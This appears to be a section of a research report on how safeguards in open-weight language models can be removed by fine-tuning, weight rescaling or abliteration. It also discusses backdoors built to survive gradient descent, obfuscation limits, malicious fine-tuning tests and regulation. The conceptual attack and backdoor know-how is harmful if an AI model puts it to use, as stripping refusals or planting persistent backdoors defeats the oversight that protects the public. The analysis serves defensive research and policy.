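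The results do not support a conclusion that broad. On held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was six points behind the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, chance could explain that gap, as well as part of the improvement from 45.3 to 54.0 percent. The researchers also sped up only the filtered model, although by their own argument a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The unfiltered model might have become faster too.

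The attack was also narrow. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues note that other optimisers need their own analysis. It lasted 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps. Their attacks trained on hazardous documents, not on questions from the test itself. Training on multiple-choice questions can teach a model to exploit the format. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores about as well on the full test as the ordinary filtered model did on the held-out questions.

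Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and the evidence supports that narrower claim well. The speed of a short attack depends partly on the scale of the weights, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. Tests of resistance should therefore include rescaling the weights as well as varying the learning rate. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

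Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtering alone can fail quickly when the attacker tunes the training settings. They trained models with up to about one billion weights on web text from which they had removed most medical documents, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers using whichever settings worked fastest. The largest filtered model needed only 0.1 million tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, compared with 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment with filtered biology. Some of the difference probably arises because the unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on web pages, so an attacker could catch up partly by learning the style of medical papers.

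Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on general text hardly changed. The factor was 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what the largest model had trained on.

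This result has been measured but not proved. The measurement would be worth repeating after rescaling the model, because GradDiff, an unlearning method that also raises the loss on unwanted text, lost much of its resistance when Rosati and colleagues rescaled a model that used it.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that any neural network has an equivalent version that no amount of gradient descent will change, whatever the loss. The paper considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a bank and hides a backdoor in it. The bank might try to remove the backdoor with extra training, and the theorem shows that this can fail completely.

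The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the sum of the three outputs is at least 1.5. The copies are identical, so the sum is always 0 or 3.

A change to one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's output. The sum may fall from 3 to 2 or rise from 0 to 1, but the vote stays the same. A small change to a weight in the voting unit doesn't change the vote either, because 0 and 3 are both far from the threshold. Since no small change to any single weight alters the output, the slope of the loss is zero for every weight. Each step of gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged, since θ − η · 0 = θ.

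Someone who can edit the network can easily defeat this scheme. The copies are visible in the file, so they can keep one and delete the rest. Changing the same weight in two copies at once would also change the result of the vote, but gradient descent misses this because it calculates the slope for each weight with all the others held fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a customer who trains the network as delivered and never inspects it.

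The proof also depends on units that output only 0 or 1, whereas a language model produces probabilities that change gradually. If the outputs of three copies were averaged, a small change in any copy would slightly change the result, so the gradient would no longer be zero. As with SpecDef, the construction would also block useful training along with harmful training.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe another kind of backdoor that usually survives gradient descent. It affects only part of the network and responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. On all other inputs, the part of the network that checks signatures gives the same negative result, so with suitable units its weights receive no gradient. A safeguard can't avoid gradients this way, because it has to respond to ordinary harmful requests.

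### Hiding how the model works

In all these cases, the attacker succeeds by understanding the network and editing it. Program obfuscation would try to prevent this by turning a program into another one that gives the same outputs but hides how it works. If a developer could obfuscate a language model together with its filter, people could run the combined program on their own machines without being able to find and remove the filter.

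Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can work on every program if it must hide everything except the program's outputs. Most work since then has aimed at a weaker property called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody with feasible computing power should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. Since about 2020, cryptographers have known how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions. The definition does not cover safety filters, though, so a developer would still have to prove that nobody could extract the unfiltered model from the obfuscated one.

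These methods need far too much computation for a language model. They generally treat a program as a circuit of simple logic gates and add an enormous number of operations for each gate. Published implementations have handled only tiny functions, such as checking whether an input matches a short secret string. A model with eight billion weights performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, and each of those would need many gates.

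An obfuscated model would also lose much of what makes open weights useful. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an earlier construction, which uses obfuscation to disguise a bad model as a good one, produces something that doesn't look like the output of any ordinary training algorithm. An obfuscated language model would no longer be a stack of matrices that a graphics processor can multiply quickly, and its users could not fine-tune it.

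Even perfect obfuscation would leave the outputs visible. An attacker could use the program's answers to harmless questions to train another model, then fine-tune that model on harmful data. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work explore functional encryption, which lets someone compute only approved functions of encrypted data. They also suggest hardware attestation, which already runs at a practical speed but relies on trust in the hardware instead of a proof.

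## Whether a removable safeguard is still worth building

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove a safeguard from them with enough time and data, so developers have to decide whether a safeguard that lasts only for a while is worth building. It may require more training time, make the model less capable, and make people too confident about releasing it.

### One removal can serve everyone

A developer chooses a defence before release and can't change it in copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can study those copies for years, using methods invented after the developer tested the defence.

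Only one attacker has to succeed in removing a safeguard. If 500 people try independently, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Anyone who succeeds can upload the altered weights, and others can then use them without knowing how to train a model.

People already share altered models widely. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. Abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights directly. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts probably include many versions of the same few models, and they don't show how many people use them or for what. But some altered models clearly do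 harm. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Versions of an open-weight model with weakened safeguards can appear soon after the model is announced. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, in August 2026. By early September, the Californian startup Abliteration was offering a version without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo. A Hugging Face user has published another version that, in the user's own tests, refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

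However, GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. (They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.) The altered versions therefore show how fast people copy a model once its safeguards are removed, but not how long stronger safeguards would hold.

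### When a safeguard encourages release

A weak safeguard can do harm if it persuades a developer or regulator to accept a release they would otherwise have rejected. Developers of biological models have already cited data filtering as a reason to publish weights, although Maiwald and colleagues undid the filters in their protein models for less than $80 each. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

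Suppose that releasing a model without a safeguard would cause expected harm H, and that the safeguard prevents a share s of it. If the safeguard also raises the chance of release from p to q, the expected harm changes from pH to q(1 − s)H. It falls only if

q < p / (1 − s).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the safeguard reduces expected harm only if the chance of release stays below 62.5 percent.

Sceptics expect s to be small and worry that q will be much larger than p. A defender can answer that many developers would publish their weights anyway. For those developers, p and q are both 1, so any safeguard that prevents some harm is an improvement. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that open weights let users rely on a model that a provider can't change or withdraw, and that some safety research needs access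 to the weights.

### Whom a temporary safeguard stops

Many people who weaken a safeguard do so by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data. They would benefit from a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, even if an attacker could remove it in an afternoon. Accidental damage may well be more common than deliberate removal, since far more people fine-tune models for ordinary work than to cause harm, but nobody seems to have counted the accidental cases.

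Deliberate attackers also differ in skill and money. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of the biology data used in its tests of an OpenAI model. Removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. The Combating Terrorism Center describes the results of abliteration, one way of removing them, as uncertain on the largest models, with a loss of performance in many cases.

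But an unskilled attacker can download a model that someone else has altered, so the benefit depends partly on what hosting platforms allow. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found that similar models remained. The rule is hard to apply because a model with its refusals removed also has legitimate uses, such as testing a company's own defences. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn about hosting such models.

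Delay is useful if defenders have something to do with the extra time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar skills. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

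This is good evidence that a few months can matter, but the delay came from keeping the weights private, not from a safeguard inside them. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard in the weights can delay attackers for months only if they need that long to find suitable data or a working method.

It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The evidence is weak, though, because a month is short and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Defenders had also already found some vulnerabilities, which may have made attacks harder.

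Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If that is right, temporary safeguards are worth having mainly because they give people time to prepare.

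Several imperfect safeguards can also give strong protection together if they fail independently. If each of three safeguards stops 80 percent of attackers, only 0.8 percent (0.2³) get past all of them. Safeguards in the same weights are unlikely to be this independent, because one round of fine-tuning can weaken them all. In *Deep Ignorance*, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the relevant documents. Controls outside the model add more protection. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence no matter which model the customer used.

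### The most that resistance can cost an attacker

The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 305 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion. The models have the same number of weights in both cases, so the computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or 0.055 percent.

An attacker can therefore run the whole attack for about 1/1,800 of the cost of the original training. If the attack costs $50, consistent with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars, the original training would have cost around $90,000.

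That larger figure is the upper limit for any defence. If tampering took more effort than training a new model, an attacker with the necessary skill and training data could ignore the released weights and train a model without the safeguard. A defence that resists 10,000 steps therefore provides very little of the protection that is possible in principle.

The ceiling is probably lower for a model with missing knowledge, because an attacker needs to teach it only the missing subject. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8.5 percent of the training documents, or about 47 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Training the finished model on all of them would take about 150 times as much computation as the largest attack and cost about $8,000. The filter removed much of that text only because it contained suspicious keywords, so an attacker who could pick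 out the useful documents would probably need far less training.

The cost of training an equally capable model limits how much protection a defence can add, and that limit falls as training gets cheaper. Suppose a defence raises the cost of tampering with a model to $20,000, while better training methods halve the cost of building an equally capable one every year. If a new model costs $90,000 at first, it would cost $45,000 after one year, $22,500 after two and $11,250 after three. By then, the defence would no longer matter to an attacker who could train a model. Cheaper processors would lower both costs, so many more people may later be able to afford an attack that only a wealthy group can afford today.

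An attacker can also switch to another equally capable open-weight model. If that model has only ordinary refusals, the attacker can remove them with a few examples, and a better defence on the first model makes no difference. Tamper resistance is therefore most valuable when the protected model is more capable than any undefended alternative, or when all the leading open-weight developers adopt it. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 is already a strong, poorly defended alternative that is available to everyone.

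### Testing the model as if the safeguard were gone

A developer can avoid relying on a safeguard by assuming that someone will remove it and measuring what the model can do afterwards. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the resources to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that achieve a goal. Training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The researchers also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity,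 with 264 practice hacking challenges.

The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Test | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the rest |
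| Outside biology tests, run with SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | None completed without hints, by this or any other model tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model.

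The test is more useful than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on how long the refusals last. It also showed that one safeguard was weak. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's original training, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

However, a real attacker might get further. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attack methods also improve while the published weights stay available, so a test from 2025 can't show what someone will be able to do with the same model in 2028.

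Comparing each new model with existing ones can also let risk build up, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering each model's absolute danger as well.

Malicious fine-tuning is also of little help to a developer once a model is dangerous without its safeguards, except as a reason to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level. They think safe releases will then probably need new approaches, including training that resists fine-tuning, as well as better protection for society against biological and cyber threats. Testing models on the assumption that their safeguards will be removed therefore shows which ones can be released without tamper resistance, but doesn't replace work on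 tamper resistance for the others.

Developers of stronger open-weight models do not seem to have published a comparable test in 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of none besides OpenAI's when their paper appeared in March. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it also published the model's scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. Such scores already suggested that the model would be dangerous without refusals. Testing it after further training for harm could have shown how much more dangerous an attacker could make it.

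### What governments ask of developers

Governments widely accept that open weights make safeguards easier to remove, but few have turned this into specific requirements. In a passage quoted by Daily AI Bites, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that these models' safeguards are easier to remove. The report, which experts wrote to inform governments, assesses evidence but does not set rules.

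The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in 2024 that developers might weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. It added that people had only a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. In its first draft of voluntary guidance, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged that sharing weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. NIST's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), added advice for other companies in the supply chain.

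As of early September 2026, no federal policy required AI developers to build specific safeguards into their models, and a voluntary programme of pre-release safety checks did not cover open models, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Government institutes do test some open models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how often a Chinese open-weight model could turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. Fasano and colleagues cite a similar American assessment of GLM-5.3 from September.

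The European Union comes closer to asking for tamper resistance. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The exemption for free and open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

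Under the code, developers should build safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and should take their release strategy into account. The suggested measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in stages, beginning with registered users, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Refusal training alone would be hard to defend as robust for an open-weight model, because it takes so few examples to remove. But the code doesn't specify how much attacker effort a safeguard must withstand, so developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about what is enough.

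Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another party's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/600 of that threshold, so someone who removes a safeguard would usually stay far below it, though other laws may still apply.
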